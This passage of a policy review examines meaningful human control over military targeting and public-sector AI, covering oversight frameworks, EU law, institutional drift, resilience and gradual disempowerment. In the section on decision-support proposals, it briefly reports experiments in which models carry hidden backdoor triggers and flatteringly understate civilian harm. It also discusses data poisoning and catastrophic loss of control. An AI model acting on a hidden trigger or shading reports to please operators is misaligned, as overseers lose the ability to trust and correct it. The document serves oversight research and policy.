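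DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, proposes a simpler test, under which control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". He imagines an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. She shapes the list by writing the request, but if even the developer does not understand how the platform chose the targets, her control is an illusion. The analyst does not need to read the code, just as a soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newtonian physics.

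Other definitions of human control require more. Of the four that DiNapoli compares, three (from Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control) require that people be able to intervene. The fourth, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires only informed decisions, trained operators and a well-tested weapon. DiNapoli agrees with the think tank, partly because at least 30 countries already use defensive systems with some autonomy.

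Despite this disagreement, more than 70 states backed a binding version of the standard at talks in Geneva in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that policies built on human control will need a careful classification of the ways people can exert it.

### Extending the standard to decision support

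Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that a decision-support system can weaken human control even though it does not fire weapons itself. They think the person is there mainly as a fail-safe, to catch the machine's mistakes, and that someone with too little time cannot do this even with full authority to say no.

Leaders have little time to respond to a nuclear warning, because a missile usually reaches its target in less than 30 minutes. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that this leaves out the time needed to check the alarm. Good test results give an error rate, but they cannot show whether today's alarm is one of the rare false ones. AI systems also make mistakes that no human observer would make, and officers may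 struggle to find out why a system raised the alarm. If AI recognised a launch four minutes sooner than the existing procedure, for example, but officers needed six extra minutes to verify its answer, leaders would have two minutes less to decide. Amoroso and colleagues do not estimate either figure, so their argument gives a reason to doubt that AI would save time but does not show that leaders would have less of it overall.

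In their other scenario, commanders create the shortage themselves. The scenario relies on reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which quote anonymous sources. One source said that automation had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another, who had worked with Lavender, a system that marks suspected militants, described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was male. Lavender was reportedly wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Checking the person's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no link to any armed group.

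One officer can approve 100 names in about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each, but would need 50 hours to spend half an hour on each. A commander who wants real review therefore has to find many more reviewers or accept far fewer targets. DiNapoli quotes a statement in which the Israeli military gives a different account. It says another system, the Gospel, makes recommendations to a researcher, with the aim of fully matching what people identify for themselves.

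Amoroso and colleagues adapt a Red Cross standard for autonomous weapons to cover such systems. Decision-makers must be able to check whether what the system has detected is true, form a well-informed judgement of its advice, estimate what acting on it would do in the real world, and reject what does not hold up. They suggest three ways to achieve this:

- Designers should build in pauses before high-stakes decisions and warn users when they are likely to rely on the machine too much.
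- Armies should define who is responsible for what when a system is designed, deployed and used.
- Training should teach operators to doubt the system as well as to operate it.

They would like a treaty to make these measures binding. But relations between the major powers are poor and some states are leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so they propose national doctrine and military manuals as a second-best option.

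### What overseers need

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe more generally what overseers need to be useful. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of psychologists, computer scientists, lawyers and others. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

One of their examples is a radiologist who reviews an AI tool's reading of head scans. To catch a mistake, she must have the right information in time, notice the sign that something is wrong, and interpret it correctly. She then needs the skill, authority and willingness to overrule the tool, and a practical way to intervene in the time she has. A weakness at any point can undo the rest. If overseers noticed 80 per cent of errors, correctly interpreted 80 per cent of those, and acted on 80 per cent of the errors they understood, they would stop only about 51 per cent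 of all errors.

Human control also depends on operators being willing to overrule the system, which is easy to miss. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting the machine's output quickly. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who overrules a system takes the blame if the decision turns out badly, while one who follows it can blame the machine. An operator worried about their career may therefore find it safer to agree, even when they have doubts.

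Some errors are invisible to a person who sees one case at a time. In the benefits office, for example, no caseworker could have seen from a single file that one district was getting too many checks. Gaube and colleagues therefore want at least three layers of oversight: people who check individual outputs, people who watch the system's overall behaviour and can have it redesigned or retrained, and people who enforce laws and contracts.

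Gaube and colleagues also turned their framework into a questionnaire and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The questionnaire can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but this is not evidence that organisations which use it have fewer accidents.

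### Proposals for armies

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only recommends targets. DiNapoli cites three technologies that the US military tested in 2020. TITAN combines data from many sources, Prometheus uses that data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches targets with weapons. Together they carry out much of the process between detecting a target and firing at it, but the directive applies to none of them because none is a weapon.

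Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, make four recommendations for closing the gap:

1. Extend the directive to decision support. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The military would keep readable records of the system's reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as a means or method of warfare.
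2. Pay for research on reliability and security. This includes protection against enemies who corrupt training data or feed a system false sensor readings, and trials under time pressure in realistic simulations.
3. Set standards for buying systems. Suppliers might have to provide reasoning records that faithfully reflect how a system reached its answer, and declare where its workings cannot be interpreted.
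4. Train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise the ways in which these systems fail.

The technical failures that worry Rosen and Anderson-Samways come from experiments. They include models that behave well in testing but act against their operators when a hidden trigger appears, and models that understate expected civilian harm because that is what the operator wants to hear. A careful reviewer might catch an understated figure by making a separate estimate, but has little chance of spotting a hidden trigger in advance, so the memo pairs human review with technical research. The first recommendation would probably require the biggest sacrifice from armies, since careful review at every stage loses some of the speed for which they bought the software. The memo sets no minimum review time and no limit on the number of targets per reviewer.

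Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further. The organisation prepared it for United Nations discussions in Geneva in June 2026 and called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had met several conditions:

- Systems that contribute to the use of force do not rely on unreliable data or on data that someone gathered in breach of human rights.
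- People keep meaningful control, which means that the speed and number of decisions stay within what a human mind can handle.
- Life-and-death decisions always involve informed deliberation, so that approval does not become automatic in practice.
- Systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states are open about how they use them and with what effects.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would fix the systems while armies keep using them. Human Rights Watch objects that armies are already testing them on the battlefield. The law of war requires attackers to foresee and limit the effects of their weapons and methods, and Human Rights Watch believes they cannot do this with a system whose behaviour nobody has established beforehand.

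Human Rights Watch also argues that an army should not be able to use lack of time as an excuse if it created the time pressure by choosing a fast system. The law requires "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, so commanders could otherwise plead lack of time. The argument fits the reports from Gaza well, but it fits nuclear early warning less well because there the missile's flight time sets the deadline.

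The conditions set no numerical thresholds, so governments could disagree for years about whether a system is predictable enough. The phrase "as the basis for" is also open to interpretation. It clearly covers a target list ranked by software, but an army might claim that an AI summary of intercepted calls was only one of many inputs.

### European law and a British proposal

Public offices face more detailed rules than armies, at least on paper. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, but its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes many systems for deciding on welfare, asylum and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand each system's capabilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. Article 26 requires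 the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, stresses the word "separately", because a second person who only countersigns adds little. Lawmakers can waive the rule if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where authorities have some of the strongest reasons to want such systems.

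None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies time to specify how providers can comply. It also lets an office that buys a scoring tool today arrange its staffing and targets around the tool for a year before the law requires anyone to oversee it properly.

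Britain wants an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
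- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, will adopt these ideas as a "Manchester Compact". According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he aims to have it signed at the group's summit that November. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, which makes US agreement doubtful.

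Burnham's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Control here means control over how companies develop new models, which is quite different from a caseworker's ability to question a score, although the first guardrail could cover both. The announcement does not specify how much time, information or authority an overseer should have, and the compact's value for embedded systems will depend on whether negotiators add these details.

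### Symbolic oversight and misplaced blame

Critics object that organisations will satisfy such rules by appointing someone to click "approve". Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control, which may be worse than having no overseer if it persuades an office to use a tool it would otherwise have considered too risky.

They propose testing oversight like any other safety measure. An office could slip known errors into the caseload and count how many its reviewers catch, as researchers do in experiments. If the reviewers miss most of them, the office knows it has to change the workload, the training or the tool. Gaube and colleagues admit that regulators would find it hard to turn this into a legal test, because the criteria are difficult to define and oversight depends on the whole organisation around the reviewer.

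Another objection is that the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame in a way that protects the company that designed or deployed it. Gaube and colleagues cite the researcher M. C. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Uber crash shows how this could happen, because the company had relied on a lone operator to make up for weak software.

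Defenders reply that responsibility should be spread properly. Amoroso and colleagues want explicit duties for designers and commanders as well as operators, and Gaube and colleagues want clear roles and a way of measuring whether each person could do their job. These proposals are hard to reconcile with Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal to make one named individual accountable for each engagement. A named commander who can refuse a target list, or demand more time to review it, has a strong reason to use that power. If the commander lacked that power, the rule would only decide in advance who takes the blame.

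### Control set in advance

Wood accepts that people should have meaningful control of weapons, but denies that they must watch or approve each attack. Wood argues that requiring this would be a "ban in disguise" and would also rule out missile-defence systems that few people object to and that often have to react without waiting for a human.

Wood argues that people can exercise control over a weapon before they launch it by setting the rules it follows, even if nobody supervises the moment of firing. For example, a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibration might confuse a tank with a bulldozer. Its operators can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night when farmers are at home. They can also limit its range, make it switch itself off after an hour, and require several sensors to agree before it attacks.

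Wood also rejects the tracking condition, under which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require weapons to respond to moral reasons. Wood argues that an owner controls a thermostat even though it does not respond to the fact that a sick colleague is coming to visit. If the room is too cold for the visitor, the owner has been forgetful but has not lost control. Likewise, no law requires a grenade to respond to moral reasons; the soldier has to do so before throwing it.

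Heather Roff, who helped to develop the standard with Moyes, replies that meaningful human control "is not, and has never been, an argument for direct physical control". She describes it as a matter of processes and rules that people create and govern, which is close to Wood's position. The Red Cross standard likewise includes limits on how long, where and on what scale a weapon operates. But it also calls for supervision and timely intervention, and Human Rights Watch has insisted on control over individual attacks, so a real disagreement remains about what happens when circumstances change after launch. If a farmer takes out a tractor at night to deal with a flood, limits set in advance may not protect the farmer, while a supervisor with a clear picture and a working link to the weapon could call off the attack. Wood answers that all weapons carry some risk of this kind, and that precautions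 must increase with the time and distance between launch and strike.

Wood is more worried about decision-support systems than about autonomous weapons. Someone planning to launch an autonomous weapon has to think through the targets, bystanders and limits beforehand, whereas someone using a decision-support system often sees the machine's recommendation first, and it influences everything they consider afterwards. Wood calls autonomous weapons "will-extending" and warns that decision-support systems can become "will-offloading", because people may let the software judge for them. Good design and training can reduce this danger. Wood's argument gives Amoroso and colleagues further reason to extend the standard to software that only advises.

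Wood's case for setting limits in advance excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because people could no longer be sure what rules such a weapon would follow. Adaptive AI in an office raises a similar problem, because limits that suit one version of a tool may not suit the next.

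## The view that institutions and incentives must change, not only oversight

Limits on a weapon or a scoring tool depend on an organisation to set them well and keep to them. Some researchers therefore look beyond the overseer to the budgets, contracts, staffing and laws that determine what an overseer can do. They share Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 premise that, in many situations, one person acting differently barely changes the level of risk. If so, an extra reviewer may catch some mistakes but does not remove their causes.

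Suppose a benefits office buys a system to assess claims for a disability allowance. The system reads each application and its medical letters and recommends approval or refusal, and a caseworker signs the decision. The office receives 1,000 applications a week, which its ten caseworkers split evenly, so they have about 20 minutes per file. The ministry funds the office according to how many claims it closes. Every year the supplier retrains the system on the office's past decisions, so a wrongful refusal is treated as correct if the claimant was too ill to appeal.

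If the office hired a second person to check every refusal, some claimants would get money they would otherwise have lost. But the funding formula would still reward speed, and next year's version of the system would still be trained on the wrongful refusals that both reviewers missed. Reviewers still matter, as the Uber crash showed, but someone with more authority than a caseworker also has to change the formula, the contract or the data.

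Proposals for addressing these causes fall roughly into five groups: foresight, rules that are revised according to their effects, preparing for harm, reforming administrative law, and measuring human influence.

### Foresight and simulation

Kilian wants governments and research institutes to look for dangerous interactions before they happen. They would start with a structural risk index, similar to the political risk indices that companies and governments use. It would score a country or organisation on how fast AI is spreading, how deeply businesses and armed forces have integrated it, how well policy is keeping up, and how much people and organisations depend on it. Good statistics exist for some of these factors, but experts would have to score others, such as military use, from press reports and budget figures. Kilian accepts that the index would rely heavily on proxies and judgement.

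Researchers could then use the scores as starting conditions for an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many actors each follow simple rules. They would run it hundreds or thousands of times to see what outcomes the actors' combined behaviour produces, and write up the most informative runs as scenarios. Officials or military planners would play through these scenarios in wargames to test their decisions.

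A ministry could build a small model of this kind before signing the contract for the eligibility system. Simulated claimants would appeal or give up. Caseworkers would rely more on the recommendation as their time per file shrank, managers would leave posts empty when claims closed quickly, and the supplier would retrain the system on the results. The ministry could then try a different funding formula and see whether wrongful refusals still accumulated. Reviewers cannot learn this from the files, because it depends on what people do after the decision.

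In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt similarly argues for preparing for rare but severe harms. Companies that build AI do not pay for damage spread across a whole society, so Kolt doubts that market forces will produce adequate safeguards and wants regulators to plan for such events. For the benefits office, such an event might be an update that rejects everyone with a certain diagnosis in the same month that the supplier goes bankrupt. Staff could not see this coming from ordinary performance figures.

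Kilian warns that a simulation with too many agents loses its usefulness, and says the aim is to find general principles, not to reproduce reality. But if the ministry leaves its own funding formula out of the simulation, the results can't show that the formula is the problem. The index could also hide problems, because Kilian would combine its scores into a total in which good policy counts in a country's favour and dependence counts against it. A country could pass several AI laws while its offices lost the last people able to decide a claim unaided, and the total might hardly change.

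Planners have long used scenarios and simulations for climate change and national security. Kilian found very little simulation work on AI governance, and offers the index only as an example of what such work could look like. Foresight does not depend on anyone reviewing individual decisions, but nobody is obliged to act on its findings.

### Rules that change with their effects

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, would build that duty into regulation. Paz treats societies as complex adaptive systems, in which people's responses to a rule change what the rule does. Paz therefore argues that regulators should introduce each rule provisionally, watch its effects, and have a way to revise or withdraw it.

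Paz gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A regulator who wants to prevent discrimination classifies systems that affect hiring, credit or access to public services as high-risk, and requires explanations, bias audits and human oversight. Companies respond by dividing each system into filters, recommendation tools and later checks, none of which is important enough by itself to count as high-risk. The paperwork is complete and the audits find nothing wrong, but discrimination continues because it comes from the way the parts work together. Small companies that cannot afford the compliance work leave the market, which strengthens the large ones.

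This could happen in the eligibility system even if auditors examined every part. Suppose one component rejects incomplete applications, another rejects weak medical evidence, and another rejects suspected fraud. Auditors approve a component if eligible rural applicants get through it at least 85 per cent as often as eligible urban ones. The figure is 90 per cent for each component, so auditors approve all three. But 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73, so eligible rural applicants get through the whole process only 73 per cent as often as eligible urban ones. A caseworker who sees only the applications that pass would have no reason to suspect this disparity.

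Paz wants regulators to examine the whole chain of decisions and judge a rule by its effects on people as well as by how many organisations comply. The scenario is an illustration, and although Paz writes that the pattern recurs whenever regulators treat a complex system as a simple one, Paz does not name a case.

Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, turns the idea into a template called Complex Systems AI Governance. It has six components, which a regulator of welfare systems could apply as follows:

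1. Separate what anyone can know before a system's launch, at launch, during use and across the wider market, so that early test results do not stand in for evidence about later harm.
2. Map which systems feed which decisions. A program that only converts doctors' letters into text looks harmless, but if the disability, housing and tax offices all use it, its errors reach all three.
3. Group the organisations involved by how they are likely to respond to a rule, since a multinational supplier can restructure its product and a small charity cannot.
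4. Spell out how a harm arises and what evidence would distinguish that explanation from others. Retraining the system will not help if the wrongful refusals come from the funding formula.
5. Simulate how suppliers and offices would react to a proposed rule before adopting it.
6. Monitor the results and set dates at which a rule automatically comes up for review.

The template comes from Paz's earlier research on why engineering students drop out of university, which combined student records with a map of course prerequisites. Where chains of prerequisites were long and rigid, a temporary delay caused by a teachers' strike could lead students with no slack to drop out for good. An adviser who looked only for weak students would miss this risk, much as a regulator who looked only for risky systems would miss a bad combination of ordinary ones.

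The comparison is helpful, but it does not show that the template works for AI. Paz acknowledges that universities have detailed records of individual students over many years, while data on AI systems are scattered and often commercially sensitive. Companies can also keep adapting to a rule, and they have more money and more reason than students to influence whoever writes it. Nobody has yet applied the template to AI, and its components remain abstract.

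Of the five families, this one depends least on people checking individual decisions. Its weakness is that a regulator with the power to tighten a rule when harm appears can also loosen it when suppliers complain, and every review date gives suppliers another chance to complain. The European Union postponed the AI Act's main oversight duties before they took effect, so it had no results to learn from.

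### Adaptation and recovery

A third group of researchers accepts that some harmful uses will get past any rule. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. They see this as a necessary complement to controlling developers, which gets harder as costs fall. The computing needed to train GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

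Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not just because pedestrians became more careful. Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence stops it from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. One of their examples is the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, which is close to what could happen in the benefits office.

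| Type of measure | For AI decision-makers in general | For the eligibility system |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Restrict automation in high-stakes fields until systems have proved trustworthy | Let the system recommend approvals but not refusals |
| Defence | Require human approval, audit decisions and protect whistleblowers | Have a caseworker check the medical letters before refusing a claim |
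| Remedy | Remove harmful systems from their role and share reports of incidents | Pay claimants while they appeal, and reopen similar cases when an appeal succeeds |

Bernardi and colleagues offer the general examples to prompt ideas and make no claim about how well they would work. The framework still includes oversight, since human approval is one of the defences, but it does not rely on the caseworker alone. Paying claimants during an appeal protects people the caseworker has failed. It also gives the office an incentive to decide appeals quickly, because a slow appeal then costs the office money instead of leaving the claimant with nothing.

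A society would choose among such measures by repeatedly assessing the risks, assessing possible responses, putting some into practice and measuring the results. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep this cycle going "resilience". The cycle could break down at any step. The harm may be too indirect to trace to AI, an agency may lack the money or staff to respond, or the response may come too late. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, even though smoking's link to disease is much simpler than most links between AI and social harm.

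### Keeping a way back

Recovery also depends on what an organisation has in place before a crisis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends backups that do not share the main system's weaknesses, spare capacity, and procedures for working when AI is unavailable or unsafe. To guard against a slow loss of influence, it also recommends retaining expertise, letting people contest decisions, and maintaining workable alternatives to the AI.

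Suppose the eligibility system fails for six weeks. The ten caseworkers normally use it to close the 1,000 claims that arrive each week, but without it each can close only 30, or 300 in all. The backlog grows by 700 a week and reaches 4,200. If the office can process 1,100 claims a week once the system returns, it reduces the backlog by only 100 a week and needs 42 weeks to clear it. Now suppose ten former caseworkers in other departments, who still know how to judge a claim, can help during the failure. The 20 people close 600 claims a week, so the backlog reaches 2,400 and the office clears it in 24 weeks.

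The former caseworkers would need regular practice, which costs money and doesn't increase the number of claims closed in a normal week. Under the existing formula, a manager who paid for it would look inefficient. An army whose staff officers plan with a decision-support system would face the same problem if it wanted them to stay able to plan without it. Kilian also recommends redundancy and backstops, citing the "flash crash" of 2010. The New York stock market dropped more than 1,000 points within minutes, partly because trading algorithms misread signals.

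It is easy to measure recovery badly. Imagine that the office has 20 system failures a year, ten minor and ten serious, and recovers within a week from nine of the minor ones and five of the serious ones. Its recovery rate is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. The office then prevents all the minor failures. The rate drops to 50 per cent, although the number of slow recoveries has fallen from six to five. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about existential risk with an equation:

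P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. E is a permanent loss, such as extinction or lasting disempowerment, and Q is the probability of avoiding E if C happens. Preventing the milder catastrophes can reduce the total risk even if it lowers Q. Disaster planning has limits, because gradual disempowerment might happen without any catastrophe. That risk would fall under the last term of the equation, and raising Q would not reduce it.

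The long-term goal in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is coexistence, a lasting arrangement in which people can correct, restrict or replace the AI without having to supervise its every action. For a ministry that uses AI to handle cases, the focus shifts from whether a caseworker signs each decision to whether the ministry could change suppliers in practice. The paper still calls control essential to the goal. Nobody has tested such an arrangement or developed a scale for measuring coexistence, so for now it remains an aim.

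Some proposals for resilience rely largely on human oversight. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) consider AI in power grids, water supply and other critical infrastructure, where failures can spread in ways that no training data covered. They match tasks to four modes of oversight. Software may balance electricity loads by itself within safety limits, because people cannot react in milliseconds, but a person must approve restoring service after a failure. In a crisis, people should set the goals and limits, though Sharma and Pursiainen concede that stress and information overload also impair human judgement. Their plan therefore relies on training and exercises to keep people capable of their role.

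### Administrative law and public capacity

Refused claimants may care less about resilience than about learning why they were refused and getting a court to act. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026), a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes changes to the US law that governs how public agencies make decisions. Caputo wants government to be "scrutable", meaning that courts, legislators and the public can understand what it does and who is responsible. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them with a high impact on the public, while the government was cutting its expert workforce.

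American courts check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave reasons, but rarely judge whether its technical conclusions are right. This works badly with AI because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. Caputo would have each agency keep a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI it relies on in making rules or deciding cases. For the eligibility system, the dossier would record what the system does, its training data, its accuracy for different groups, its stress test results, every change to it, and which official is responsible. It would also state whether the caseworkers have discretion and whether they use it. Claimants could cite gaps in the dossier in court.

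Under Caputo's rule, an agency would have to give public notice of any update that significantly changes outcomes, reasoning or the people affected, and explain the expected effects. The overall refusal rate would not be enough to detect such a change. Suppose a system refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants both before and after an update, but refusals among the 100 applicants with irregular work histories rise from 20 to 40. Their refusal rate has doubled, while refusals among the other applicants have fallen by 20. The agency could not treat this update as routine maintenance. The rule directly addresses the problem that adaptive AI creates for limits set in advance.

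Courts would then practise what Caputo calls deference to audit. If an agency had tested and monitored its system to a defined standard and obtained independent verification, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit had missed. Audit units inside agencies would do some of the auditing. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, would provide outside checks, and a central body would review the systems with the greatest impact.

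Caputo also proposes checks on the human reviewers. Agencies would track how often each official rejects the system's recommendation and audit a random sample of the officials' decisions. An official who never disagrees with the system, or who approves files faster than anyone could read them, is probably not reviewing the cases. For the most serious decisions, officials would have to write down their own reasons.

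The random audits are necessary because an override rate alone doesn't show whether caseworkers are overriding the right recommendations. Suppose two caseworkers each see 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 100. The first overrides all the wrong ones, while the second picks files at random to look diligent and, on average, corrects five errors and overturns 95 good decisions. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent, so someone has to re-examine the cases to tell them apart.

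This is still human oversight, with people overseeing the overseers. The larger change is that the agency becomes legally required to correct the system. Caputo points out that a successful appeal against one biased official among thousands corrects one decision, whereas a court order to fix an agency's software improves every later case. But a fault in shared software also affects every claimant until somebody finds it.

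Suppliers could obstruct all of this by calling the details of a model trade secrets or making it expensive to switch to a competitor. Caputo recommends contracts with rights to audit and to move data elsewhere, and confidential disclosure to courts. For core functions, governments may need to build the systems themselves. With a publicly built eligibility system, the ministry could change the software without a supplier's permission. But it would need engineers it may not have, and the new system would not change a funding formula that rewards fast closure.

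Caputo recognises that the plan adds procedure to a government that already has too much. The plan depends on agencies being able to reuse audits across many cases, so that the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what they oversee. If the cost grows just as fast, Caputo writes, the proposal fails and the dossier becomes another layer of paperwork. Federal guidance already covers inventories, risk assessment and monitoring of AI, so parts of the dossier have a basis in current practice. The duty to give notice of model changes and the new standard for courts are still proposals.

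### When safety procedures drift

An audit can also be complete and honest while the standard behind it slips. This is the concern of Barkett and colleagues, who argue that organisations can follow every safety procedure and still move towards disaster. They identify four mechanisms in earlier accidents:

- Pressure to produce makes caution look like an obstacle, until those who want to stop have to prove that there is a danger.
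- People treat the absence of a disaster so far as evidence of safety.
- The division of work keeps warnings from reaching anyone with the authority to act on them.
- Outside overseers grow close to the organisation and stop checking independently.

Before the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, engineers had documented damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them through the normal process. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators were used to handling small faults informally, so information about the faults never reached people who could have seen the pattern. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and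 managers at the regulator overruled some of its engineers.

Barkett and colleagues write about AI developers, but a public office could drift in the same way. Suppose the benefits office promises to suspend the eligibility system if an audit finds that more than 2 per cent of refusals are wrong. The first audit finds 2.4 per cent. Suspension would create a huge backlog, so a committee notes that no serious complaint has come in and raises the limit to 3 per cent. A year later the figure is 3.3 per cent, and the committee has a precedent for raising the limit again. The dossier records each change and signature correctly. No one has broken a rule, but the office now accepts an error rate at which it had promised to suspend the system.

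The remedies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* are mostly about who holds power. People responsible for safety should not report to managers under pressure to release a product, and those managers should not be able to overrule them. Moving to the next stage of a release should require positive evidence of safety, and objections should receive written answers. Investigators should be independent and publish their findings, as the NTSB does, and staff should be able to report problems anonymously and without blame, as they can in aviation. In the benefits office, oversight would move to an outside body that does not answer to the people who need the claims closed. That body would set the 2 per cent limit and decide whether to suspend the system.

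The evidence that AI developers are drifting is suggestive at best. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found such drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Their three cases all ended in disaster, so these cannot show how often organisations drift and then correct themselves. They acknowledge that developers' revised safety policies and the departures of safety researchers could also be signs of organisations learning under difficult conditions. AI developers talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did, but awareness may not help if the pressures stay the same.

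Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell learning from drift. They expect an organisation that is learning to change its safety rules after new information about safety, and one that is drifting to loosen them after competitive events, such as a rival's release. Researchers could test this using the public revision histories of companies' safety policies, but Barkett and colleagues leave that to future research. A similar test for the benefits office would compare when it raised its error limit with the dates of audits and budget deadlines.

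### Measuring and protecting human influence

Even an accurate, well-audited AI system could leave people with little say over what it does. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them. They want researchers to measure human influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and its role in making and applying laws. Governments could then limit what AI may decide or own, require human oversight of critical decisions, tax the income that AI generates, and make democratic processes faster and more representative.

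The ministry could measure influence over the eligibility system by making a change and checking how the system responds. Suppose parliament votes to extend the allowance to people with a newly recognised illness. If 15 such people apply each week and the system goes on refusing them for 12 weeks, 180 people have lost money because the software was slow to reflect parliament's decision. The ministry could also give caseworkers a set of old files without the system's recommendations and compare their decisions with those of an expert panel. If the caseworkers did worse from one year to the next, the ministry would know they were losing skill before a failure revealed it. It could also track how often new evidence from a claimant changes the result on appeal.

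These figures could move in different directions. For example, an office might carry out new laws faster while its caseworkers forget how to judge a claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore suggests that separate measures may be more informative than a single score. Kilian's index would add a broader measure of dependence, with falling demand for workers alongside rising automation as a warning sign.

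More human influence is not always better. Caputo argues that human officials are often inconsistent and sometimes biased, and that a single system is easier to test and correct than thousands of people. When a caseworker overrules the system out of prejudice, the override rate still counts this as human influence. But the argument about disempowerment concerns citizens' influence, and sometimes the best way to protect that is to prevent an official from ignoring the law. Measures can also become targets. If the ministry required caseworkers to override 5 per cent of recommendations, they would do so whether or not 5 per cent were wrong.

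Public bodies already collect some of the data needed to test influence, such as appeal results and staff numbers, but they would have to agree on how much loss of influence is too much. Kulveit and colleagues also call for mandatory human oversight, which again runs into the problem of the caseworker with 20 minutes per file. A tax on automated decisions would go further towards changing incentives, especially if the proceeds paid for caseworkers who could still decide a claim alone. But the government that would have to impose the tax also saves money by employing fewer caseworkers.

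## The view that societies will notice and push back

A government that cuts caseworkers to save money may have to hire them back if voters, unions or courts insist. Accounts of slow catastrophe give this possibility little space. They describe harm that builds up for years while the people who suffer it mostly put up with it. Critics doubt that people would stay passive through such large changes, though they disagree about whether the reaction would be orderly.

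### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, set out the objection at length in August 2026. He finds only reinforcing feedback in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" and in the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In both accounts, nothing people do in response slows the harm. Jedlička blames technological determinism, the assumption that a technology follows its own logic while society adjusts to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

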